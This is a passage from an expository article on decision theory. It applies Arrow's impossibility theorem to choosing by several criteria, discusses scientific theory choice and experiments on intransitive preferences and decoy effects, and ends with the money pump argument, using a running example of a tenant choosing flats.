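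This works fully only if the tenant cares about the tests themselves. If the tenant cares about rent itself, the cutoff escapes the theorem by using levels of rent as well as their order. Under a limit of 900, flats at 800 and 900 tie but flats at 850 and 950 do not, although the cheaper flat ranks first in both pairs. The tenant may also be indifferent between two flats when one is better in every respect, as with x and w, so unanimity fails for the underlying rankings.

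Amartya Sen's reply to Arrow was to use such information openly. *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (Okasha 2011) explains how this works. Each criterion gives every option a number instead of a place in a ranking, and independence requires the order of two options to depend only on their own numbers. The impossibility still holds if the zero and unit of each criterion's scale are arbitrary and can be changed separately from those of the other criteria. For any two flats, such a change can turn their numbers on a criterion into any other two numbers in the same order, so only the order counts.

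The impossibility disappears if the tenant can compare gains on different criteria. If an hour of sun is worth 50 a month to the tenant and each minute of the journey costs 4, the adjusted rents are 850 for x, 810 for y and 910 for z, so y comes first. If the rent of x fell from 800 to 750, x would overtake y even though the ranking by rent would stay the same. This violates Arrow's independence condition but not Sen's version of it.

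A limited comparison can be enough. If each criterion has a natural zero and only positive values, percentage gains are the same in any unit. The tenant can divide the hours of sun by the rent and by the minutes of travel, and measuring the journey in hours would not change the order. This gives 1/20,000 for x, 1/7,200 for y and 1/5,000 for z, so z comes first. Both methods meet the revised premises but give different orders, so the tenant still has to decide which one reflects the right trade-offs.

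The remaining reply is that independence may be the wrong requirement. Holliday and Kelley keep part of it. In their model, the advantage of x over y depends only on how the voters rank those two, but the advantage needed for a strict preference can depend on the other options. Suppose flat x is better than flat y on two of three equal criteria. If a third flat, z, is the worst on every criterion, there is no reason not to prefer x to y. If instead the three rankings form a cycle, the flats are in symmetrical positions, so the same two-to-one advantage can't justify putting x above y.

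One rule of this kind ranks x above y only if x beats y and every flat that beats x also beats y. The resulting relation is transitive but leaves many pairs unranked. When no votes tie, the flats with no other flat ranked above them form the uncovered set, one of the methods for dealing with cycles.

Independence also prevents a method from using the fact that each criterion is itself a ranking. Suppose two criteria were cyclic, putting x over y, y over z and z over x, and a third put each pair the opposite way. The votes on each pair would be the same as for the three rankings that together form a cycle. A method that looks at one pair at a time and treats the criteria alike must therefore give the same result in both cases. *Arrow's theorem and theory choice* (2014) likewise accepts that the theorem reflects a problem of information but denies that the problem lies in what goes into the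 method.

Giving up independence causes more trouble for a tenant than for an electorate. As Bouyssou and colleagues point out, an election usually has a fixed list of candidates, while the options in a multicriteria problem often change during the decision. A tenant who lets z influence the order of x and y has to reconsider that order whenever a listing is added or removed. Comparing gains seems the better reply when the tenant can put a rough price on an hour of sun, and relaxing independence seems better when the tenant has only the rankings.

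### Choosing between scientific theories

Philosophers of science have debated these replies in detail. In 1977 Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, listed five criteria for a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Kuhn held that there is no unique algorithm for choosing a theory, because scientists who agree on the list may weigh the criteria differently.

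Okasha argued in 2011 that if the five criteria only rank theories and Arrow's premises are reasonable for science, there is no acceptable algorithm for choosing between theories. This would be a much worse problem than Kuhn's, which was that there are too many. Making accuracy a dictator, with the other criteria to break ties, would avoid the impossibility. But data contain random errors, and a scientist who always prefers the closer fit will choose needlessly complicated theories that fit the errors. The impossibility also does not arise with only two theories, as in most of Kuhn's examples, but scientists often have three or more to consider.

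Okasha prefers Sen's way out, which is to use more information than rankings. In Bayesian statistics, for example, a scientist multiplies the probability of a theory before seeing the evidence by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. Because both are numbers and not just ranks, their product can order the theories without a dictator. Other criteria are harder to measure. Okasha doubts anyone can compare differences in fruitfulness, and Stegenga, in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, thinks the necessary comparisons will rarely be possible.

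Morreau objects that the criteria can't rank theories in every possible way. How well a theory fits depends on the data, but the ranking by simplicity stays the same whatever the data are. The possible rankings by fit are also limited when one theory includes another. A straight line is a special case of a parabola, so the best straight line never fits better than the best parabola. In Morreau's model with seven theories and two criteria, fit and simplicity, universality would require a method to handle more than 2.2 billion combinations of rankings, but at most 511 can occur.

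In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (2015), Okasha accepted that universality is inappropriate if the simplicity ranking is fixed. But Arrow's conclusion can hold on much smaller domains, and Okasha did not know whether it held for two criteria when one is fixed and the other can rank the theories in any way. John Weymark had found part of the answer. When neither criterion has ties, some methods satisfy the other premises, but any three theories include at least one pair that a single criterion always decides.

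Such a method is easy to construct. For example, one could put the simplest theory first, however badly it fits, and order the others by accuracy. The resulting ranking is always transitive, the method respects unanimity and independence, and neither criterion is a dictator. But no scientist should use it. Even when a restricted domain allows a method that meets these conditions, there may be no good one.

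Morreau also proves a theorem that applies even when each criterion's ranking of the theories is fixed. A domain is rich if every pattern of rankings of three options occurs for some three of the available theories, which may be a different three for each pattern. On a rich domain, a method has a dictator if it respects unanimity and treats any two pairs alike whenever the criteria order them in the same way. Morreau gives an example with twelve theories. This version suits a tenant, who may see hundreds of flats with fixed rents and wants to use the same weights for all of them. Morreau notes that scientists need not treat all pairs alike, since the importance of fit and simplicity could differ between physics and ecology.

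Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, proposes that scientists grade theories on a scale such as Excellent, Very Good, Good, Fair and Poor, instead of ranking them. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* had suggested something similar. Boyer-Kassem applies Balinski and Laraki's results on voting to theory choice and shows that, with grades, infinitely many methods satisfy counterparts of Arrow's premises. Boyer-Kassem keeps a form of universality because scientists need one method for many different choices, even if the simplicity of each theory is fixed.

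The proposal selects Majority Judgment, which compares theories by their median grades. It is the only method that meets a further condition, which limits the effect of mistaken or exaggerated grades when the criteria conflict over a pair of theories. If two theories have the same median, the one with higher grades next to the median wins. If neither theory is higher on all of these grades, the one for which they are closer together wins.

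Boyer-Kassem suggests how an astronomer around 1600 might have graded two theories.

| Theory | Accuracy | Consistency | Simplicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ptolemy | Good | Good | Fair |
| Copernicus | Good | Bad | Very Good |

Both theories have a median grade of Good. The remaining grades are Good and Fair for Ptolemy, and Very Good and Bad for Copernicus. Ptolemy's are closer together, so Ptolemy wins. If simplicity counts double, the middle grades are Good and Fair for Ptolemy but Very Good and Good for Copernicus, so Copernicus wins. Two astronomers who agree on every grade can therefore disagree about the theories if they weight the criteria differently, as Kuhn thought.

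Grading still requires comparisons between criteria, since a Good for simplicity has to mean the same as a Good for accuracy. Statements that compare levels like this had seemed odd to Okasha. Boyer-Kassem replies that scientists already grade like this when they review papers and grant applications. The comparison is less demanding than pricing an hour of sun, but a ranking does not supply it.

Majority Judgment also departs from weighted voting in a way that a chooser may dislike. Suppose two theories have these grades, with equal weights.

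| Theory | Accuracy | Scope | Simplicity | Fruitfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Good | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Second | Excellent | Fair | Fair | Poor |

On accuracy, scope and simplicity alone, the first theory's median grade is Good and the second's is Fair, so the first wins. If we add fruitfulness, on which both are Poor, the two middle grades are Good and Poor for the first theory and Fair and Fair for the second. The second then wins because its middle grades are closer together. In a weighted vote, by contrast, a criterion on which two options tie cannot change their order.

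## Choices by criteria that maximise no single relation

A vote on several criteria can produce a cycle, and changing the menu can reverse a choice that depends on scores. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people who compare options on several criteria choose in these ways.

### Partners, gambles and applicants

May asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. Partner x was very intelligent, plain-looking and well off; y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor; and z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Intelligence, looks and wealth rank the partners in the same three ways as rent, light and the commute ranked the flats in the first cycle. A student who always chose the partner who was better on two of the three criteria would choose x over y, y over z and z over x.

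Seventeen students produced this cycle. If all the students had chosen by tossing coins, we would expect about eight to produce it, since each would have one chance in eight. But each student compared each pair only once, so we can't tell how many would have made the same choices again.

Tversky asked people to make the same choices many times, and counted a person as preferring x to y if they chose x more than half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if someone chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, they also choose x over z at least half the time.

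The first experiment used five gambles. A player won the prize with the stated chance and otherwise won nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore these differences and take the larger prize when choosing between neighbouring gambles, but to take the better chance when choosing between a and e. This rule is a lexicographic semiorder, in which the chooser compares the options on the most important criterion and uses the next one only if the difference is too small to count.

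Eighteen Harvard students took a preliminary test, and Tversky invited back the eight whose choices showed this pattern. They chose 20 times from each pair over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their answers. The first student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the expected direction, and Tversky counted five of the violations as statistically significant. One student described using almost exactly the predicted rule and, when asked whether it could lead to intransitive choices, replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

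The effect depended on the spacing of the gambles. Among 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with the gambles in the table. Only 6 did when the gaps between the chances of winning were twice as large, and 8 did when the gaps between prizes were reduced to 10 cents.

In the second experiment, 36 students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. The instructions described ability as the most important factor but warned that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Fifteen students mostly ignored small differences in ability but chose the applicant with more ability when the difference was large. Tversky gave them new profiles spaced to suit their thresholds, and each student chose three times from every pair. Their majority choices formed a cycle in 31% of the sets of three profiles. The best-fitting transitive preferences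 predicted 20%, and the threshold rule predicted 30%. None of the students had noticed the cycles. One who saw the record said there must have been a mistake, but thought the rule was reasonable.

### One person as an electorate

These experiments define a preference by a majority of one person's choices, and majorities can form a cycle even when every voter has a ranking. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a professor who always meets a student at the nearest available place. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so the order of the three places by distance changes each day. Over a term she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three. Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, although she follows a ranking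 every time.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore ask whether a mixture of rankings could have produced the choices. Let P(x, y) be the proportion of the time that someone chooses x over y. If a ranking puts x above y and y above z, it also puts x above z, so any mixture of rankings satisfies the triangle inequality:

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

Suppose a person's choices come from a mixture of strict rankings. If they take x over y 90% of the time and y over z 90% of the time, both preferences must hold together at least 80% of the time, so they must take x over z at least 80% of the time. Taking x over z only 70% of the time would satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate the triangle inequality. With up to five options, a mixture of strict rankings can produce a set of proportions exactly when all the triangle inequalities hold.

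Tversky's first student took a over d 45% of the time, d over e 85% and a over e 15%. The first two proportions minus the third give 1.15, above the maximum of 1 for a mixture of rankings. But with 20 trials per pair, data from such a mixture would deviate at least this much about a third of the time. Only one of the eight students departed significantly from a mixture, and another was borderline. Iverson and Falmagne had already shown in 1985 that the original significance test was wrong, and that only one student's violation of weak stochastic transitivity survived a correct test. In 107 sets of data from groups, some of them from May's study, Regenwetter and colleagues found four significant departures, no more than expected by chance.

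They also ran a new experiment with 18 students and no preliminary selection. Each student chose 20 times from every pair in three sets of five gambles. One set updated the original gambles for inflation, another had gambles each worth $8.80 on average, and the third offered prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Of the 54 sets of choices, two departed significantly from a mixture of rankings, both from the same student.

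This is good evidence that stable cycles are less common than the 1969 results suggested, but it does not show that people's preferences are transitive. Suppose someone prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, but chooses against each preference a third of the time. Their proportions are the same as the professor's, and the triangle inequality only just holds. No test that uses only the proportions can distinguish these two people. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) warn that random procedures for choosing among three options often produce transitive choices, so a low number of cycles doesn't prove that people follow a fixed ranking.

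### Newer tests

Later researchers disagree about whether the original gambles produce the pattern. *Risky decision making*, a 2016 article, lists three studies that failed to reproduce it. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, reanalysed the 1969 data and six replications. In their model, the advantage of the gamble with the larger prize is a₀ + a₁d, where d is the number of steps between the gambles. If this changes sign between d = 1 and d = 4, the person takes the larger prize at some distances and the better chance at others, which produces a cycle. The model fitted most people's choices, and many people, like the professor, violated weak stochastic transitivity, as the model predicted.

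Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries to produce cycles, and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, objected that neither weak stochastic transitivity nor the triangle inequality properly separates transitive from intransitive preferences. The experiment had 11 sets of three lotteries and 100 participants, who made each choice twice. In Birnbaum's reanalysis of the set with the most cycles, 26 people made the same cycle of choices both times, while only 6 made the same transitive choices both times.

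Changing moods or occasional slips cannot easily explain the 26, because they would have to produce the same cycle twice. But we should expect the set with the most cycles to look unusual, and these cycles ran opposite to the direction suggested by the theory behind the lotteries. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors*, replied that the reanalysis generally supported the original findings, and that the study had not been committed to either direction.

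The best recent evidence comes from how long people take to choose. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, rely on the finding that people choose more slowly and less consistently when they are close to indifference. If cycles came from noise, most should include at least one slow choice. In one earlier experiment they reanalysed, participants violated weak stochastic transitivity in 21% of the possible cycles, and in 54% of those violations all the choices were faster than the participant's median. In another experiment, the figures were 15% and 90%.

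Their full method identifies cycles that no transitive preferences could produce, whatever form the noise takes, and they report a substantial number of them in both experiments. The conclusion depends on the link between speed of choice and strength of preference, which evidence from many other tasks supports. In the most common cycles, people accept a series of small trade-offs between money and probability but reverse them when they face one large trade-off. This fits the additive difference model, in which a large difference need not count as much as the small differences that make it up, taken together.

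### Adding an option without creating a cycle

People can also violate the weak axiom without any cycle. Suppose flat x is cheaper than flat y, but y has more light. Now add a flat d that costs more than y and has less light, though still more than x. A tenant has no reason to rent d when y is available, but adding d tends to make more people choose y over x. This is the attraction effect, which Joel Huber and colleagues first demonstrated in 1982. In the compromise effect, which Itamar Simonson demonstrated in 1989, the new flat z has even more light than y and costs even more. This makes y the middle option, and again more people choose it.

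*Reason-based choice* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2012) reports that people in these experiments usually split about equally between the first two options, but a large majority choose the favoured one after the third is added. Simonson found both effects in the same group, at roughly the same strength.

These shares imply that some people violate alpha. If everyone satisfied it, anyone who chose y from three flats would also choose y from {x, y}, so adding a flat could never increase the share of people who choose y. A person can violate alpha even if their pairwise choices contain no cycle. Someone may choose x over y, x over d and y over d, which fits the ranking x, y, d, and still choose y from all three.

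### Eliminating options in stages

Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, extend the threshold rule to menus of any size. They compare it with their more general 2007 model, in which the chooser applies several relations in a fixed order. At each stage the chooser eliminates every remaining option that another remaining option beats, and the process must end with a single option. If there are only two relations, they call this a rational shortlist method.

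Suppose flats x, y and z have rents of 800, 900 and 1,000, and get one, three and five hours of sun. A tenant first rules out any flat that costs over 100 more than another, then takes the sunniest flat left.

| Menu | Left after comparing rent | Chosen for light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {x, y} | x, y | y |
| {y, z} | y, z | z |
| {x, z} | x | x |
| {x, y, z} | x, y | y |

The choices from pairs form a cycle. The tenant also breaks alpha by taking y from all three flats but not from {y, z}.

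Manzini and Mariotti proved in 2007 that a choice function that always picks one option is a rational shortlist method exactly when it satisfies gamma and a weakened form of the weak axiom. This weakened axiom, which two-stage majority choice also satisfies, says that a chooser who takes x over y, and takes x from a large menu that includes y, never takes y from any part of that menu that contains both.

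A shortlist method satisfies the weakened axiom. Since the chooser takes x from the large menu, nothing in that menu eliminates x at the first stage, so nothing in the smaller menu does either. Since the chooser takes x over y, x beats y at one of the two stages. So x eliminates y from the smaller menu either at the first stage or at the second, when x is still there.

If a tenant takes one option from each menu, there are 24 choice functions on three flats, and shortlist methods can produce 12 of them. Six of these follow a ranking. In the other six, the choices from pairs form a cycle, and the tenant can take any of the three flats from the full menu.

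Shortlist methods cannot produce the attraction effect in someone who prefers x to both y and d in pairs, because gamma implies that this person chooses x from all three. Adding more stages does not change this. Since x wins its pair with y, x eliminates y at the first stage that ranks the two, before y could eliminate x.

Manzini and Mariotti show that, for any finite set of options, elimination by relations without cycles gives exactly the same choices as a sequence of threshold criteria. Each criterion need only sort options into good, neutral and bad, where good options beat bad ones and neutral options neither beat nor lose to any other. Without the neutral group, the procedure would be a checklist and the choices would be rational.

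They also characterise this procedure by a condition on choices that they call reducibility. There must be two options, x and y, such that removing y from any menu that contains both never changes the choice. The same must hold for the menus that remain, and so on until every remaining menu has only one option.

### A different ordering for each menu

In 2002 Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler proposed that a chooser may have several rankings and use different ones for different menus. The diner who switches from salmon to steak after hearing about the frogs' legs would have one ranking for ordinary restaurants and another for good ones. Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues (2022), in *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots*, write that the model's main weakness is that it can explain any choice function. No axiom therefore characterises it.

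With n options, n − 1 rankings are enough to explain the choices of someone who picks one option from each menu. Suppose the chooser does not take y from the full set. Each other option gets a ranking that puts it first and y second. If the chooser takes an option other than y from a menu, the ranking with that option first explains the choice. If the chooser takes y, the menu must be missing some other option, and the ranking with the missing option first makes y the best of those available.

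With three flats, this gives the rankings x, y, z and z, y, x. These rankings explain all 16 choice functions in which the tenant does not choose y from the full menu, including ones with cycles. Knowing that the tenant uses both rankings does not help predict the choices from pairs, because the rankings disagree on every pair.

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler suggested measuring how irrational a choice function is by the number of rankings needed to explain it. But as the number of options grows, the proportion of choice functions that require the maximum number approaches one, so the measure hardly distinguishes between them. The model becomes useful if we say in advance which menus go with which ranking, as with the good and ordinary restaurants.

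Weighted voting can also fit any pattern of choices from pairs if we can invent as many criteria as we like. David McGarvey showed this for majority votes in 1953. For each pair in which the chooser takes x over y, we add two criteria. One ranks x first, y second and the others after them in some order. The other ranks the others first, in reverse order, and then x and y. The two criteria agree on x and y and cancel out on every other pair. But if each criterion only sorts the options into two categories, a weighted vote can't produce a cycle, however many criteria there are. A single stable cycle would therefore be evidence against weighted voting with two-category criteria, even if we don't know what the criteria are.

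### Two criteria that bargain

de Clippel and Eliaz treat a choice by two criteria as an agreement between two people with different rankings. Each option gets a score on each criterion, equal to the number of available options that rank below it. The chooser keeps the options whose lower score is highest. We can also picture the two people looking for something that both rank first, then something that both rank first or second, and so on until they find a match.

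The table gives the scores for rent and then light with flats x and y alone, with the dominated flat d added, and with the brighter, more expensive flat z added instead.

| Menu | x | y | Third flat | Kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {x, y} | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | | x, y |
| {x, y, d} | 2, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 | y |
| {x, y, z} | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | y |

This produces both the attraction effect and the compromise effect. In the last row, the either-or tenant, who keeps every flat that is best on at least one criterion, would keep x and z and drop y. Adding the two scores instead would leave all three flats tied.

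The tenant's choices among these three flats violate beta, because x and y tie until z is added. With four flats, the same method can violate alpha. Suppose a flat v is even brighter and more expensive than z. The scores are 3 and 0 for x, 2 and 1 for y, 1 and 2 for z, and 0 and 3 for v, so the tenant keeps y and z. Without v, the tenant keeps only y.

de Clippel and Eliaz prove that this is the only method that treats the options alike and the two criteria alike, ignores unavailable options, and satisfies five other conditions:

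- Efficiency: the chooser never keeps an option that another available option beats on both criteria.
- Attraction: suppose we add an option that is worse on both criteria than something the chooser already keeps. The chooser then keeps exactly those of the old choices that beat it on both.
- No better compromise: the chooser never keeps two options if a third lies between them on both criteria.
- Removing an alternative: if we remove an option that was not the only one kept, the chooser still keeps at least one of their earlier choices.
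- Symmetry: suppose the chooser keeps both x and y, and removing some third option would make them drop x. Then removing some third option would also make them drop y.

Researchers usually can't see the two rankings, but they can assume that x is better than y on both criteria if the chooser keeps only x from {x, y}. The five conditions, restated in this way, and three more together characterise the model. Pairwise wins must be transitive. If every pair among three options ties, the chooser must keep just one of the three. If the option kept is a compromise between the other two, a fourth option can replace it as the sole choice only if the fourth also beats it in a pair.

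The bargaining model is more restrictive than using a different ranking for each menu. It allows only 21 of the 189 choice functions on three flats, and 12 of those 21 are rational. One option beats another in a pair only if both criteria favour it, so the model cannot produce a strict cycle. It cannot explain the cycles with gambles, just as elimination in stages cannot explain the attraction effect.

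### A fixed share of ballots

In Alcantud and colleagues' model, the chooser keeps an option if it appears on more than a fixed share of ballots. Each ballot lists the options in a menu that are unbeaten under some relation. The relation may contain cycles, and an option may even beat itself, in which case it never appears on that ballot.

They show that the possible choices are exactly those that satisfy alpha, whether the chooser requires one ballot, more than half, or any other share below the whole. The simple direction is that all such choices satisfy alpha. An option unbeaten in a menu is also unbeaten in any smaller menu that contains it, so it cannot lose ballots when the menu shrinks.

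For the converse, suppose the choices satisfy alpha and an option needs to be on only one ballot to be chosen. For each menu A and each option x chosen from it, we make a ballot on which everything outside A beats x, and every option except x beats itself. Option x is on this ballot only when the menu contains nothing outside A, and alpha ensures that x is chosen from all such menus. Together, the ballots reproduce the choices exactly. To require a larger share, we can add ballots that contain every option. For example, adding k − 1 of these to k ballots turns "at least one" into "more than half".

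The either-or tenant keeps a flat if it is on at least one of two ballots, one listing the cheapest flat and the other the sunniest. If we add a third ballot listing every flat and require more than half of the ballots, the choices are the same, so an observer can't tell from the choices alone which rule the tenant is using.

The number of ballots needed may differ greatly between the rules. Alcantud and colleagues give an example with six options in which the chooser drops one particular option from menus of four or more and otherwise keeps everything. Five ballots can produce these choices under majority rule, but at least ten are needed if a single ballot is enough to keep an option.

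The model allows 49 of the 189 choice functions on three flats. It excludes the overwhelmed tenant and anyone who switches from x to y when d arrives. It can produce a cycle only if the chooser sometimes chooses nothing, which Alcantud and colleagues allow. For example, suppose the ballots are the best flats by rent, light and the commute in the original cycle, and the tenant requires a majority. Then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, but the tenant takes none of the three when all are available.

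### The money pump

People often regard a cycle as a mistake, and the best-known argument for this is the money pump. Bossert and Suzumura quote a version by Howard Raiffa, in which a Mr Jones prefers property A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such preferences could come from a majority vote of cost, space and location. Jones owns A. An agent offers him C for a small payment, then B for another, and then A for another. He accepts each time and ends up where he began, with less money. The argument has five premises:

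1. Jones strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.
2. If Jones strictly prefers one property to another, he will pay some small amount to exchange them.
3. The agent can offer him the exchanges one after another.
4. Jones decides on each offer only by comparing the property he has with the one on offer.
5. It is irrational to choose in a way that leaves you with what you started with and less money.

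One reply is that premise 4 is false because Jones can look ahead. Suppose he knows that there will be at most three offers and that the agent will leave if he refuses one. When he has C and the agent offers B, he knows that if he accepted, he would then pay to swap B for A and end up with A. He prefers C to A, so he refuses. He pays once and keeps a property that he prefers to his original one.

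However, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in 2000 that foresight does not protect Jones if the agent is more persistent. Suppose that in each of three rounds the agent offers Jones the property he prefers to the one he has, even if he refused the previous offer. In the last round Jones always accepts. In the second, he accepts because he will end up with a property he prefers to the one he would get by refusing. In the first, he will end up with A if he accepts and B if he refuses. He prefers A to B, so he accepts. He pays three times and still has A, even though he foresaw everything.

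Jones can also refuse to trade. He may say that he would take A if only A and B were available, but that the agent is in effect offering him all three properties, and his preference between two does not settle what to choose from three. He thus rejects premise 2, at least when other offers are possible. This is a reasonable reply for someone whose choice function already selects an option from the full menu. A tenant who chooses y from the full menu by eliminating flats in stages can keep y and refuse to trade. But this tenant no longer acts on the preference for z over y, so the tenant's choices form a cycle only when each pair of flats is offered in isolation.

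A third reply is resolute choice, which Edward McClennen defended in 1990. Jones makes a plan at the start and follows it, even if he later prefers to do something else. Against the persistent agent, he can finish with A for nothing, C for one payment, B for two, or A for three. He should not choose the last, since he could keep A for free. But he prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B, so for each of the other plans there is also one he prefers. Resolute choice stops the agent from exploiting him, but he still needs a way to choose among properties when his preferences form a cycle.

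The argument therefore shows that someone with cyclic preferences can't safely decide by following their pairwise preferences one at a time, even if they plan ahead, though it doesn't establish that every such person will lose money.

### Cycles, ties and decoys

The money pump works only if Jones has a strict preference at every step round the cycle, so it supports only the absence of strict cycles, which is weaker than transitivity. The threshold tenant strictly prefers x to z and has no other strict preferences, so the tenant's preferences are intransitive but contain no strict cycle.

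Bossert and Suzumura use a stronger version of the argument, in which a chooser accepts any exchange that leaves them no worse off. The tenant then swaps x for y, swaps y for z, and pays to get x back. This version rules out every cycle with at least one strict preference. For a complete relation, that is equivalent to transitivity, so this version would support requiring full transitivity.

But someone who is indifferent between two flats has no reason to accept the swap. The agent could offer a small bonus for each of the first two swaps and charge more than the two bonuses combined for the third. This works if any bonus breaks a tie, but not on the threshold tenant, who ignores differences in rent below 100 and so may ignore a bonus of 1. Such ties are the ones that make preferences intransitive without a cycle, so the money pump supports full transitivity only for people who can compare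 options precisely.

A similar argument applies to the attraction effect. Suppose a tenant prefers x to y when only those two flats are available but prefers y to x when d is also on offer. An agent can show the tenant d and charge for a swap from x to y, then withdraw d and charge for a swap back. The agent can therefore exploit the tenant even if the tenant's pairwise preferences contain no cycle.

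This works only if removing d also removes its effect. If the waiter tells the diner who switched to steak that the frogs' legs have run out, the diner has no reason to pay to go back to salmon, because the restaurant is still good.
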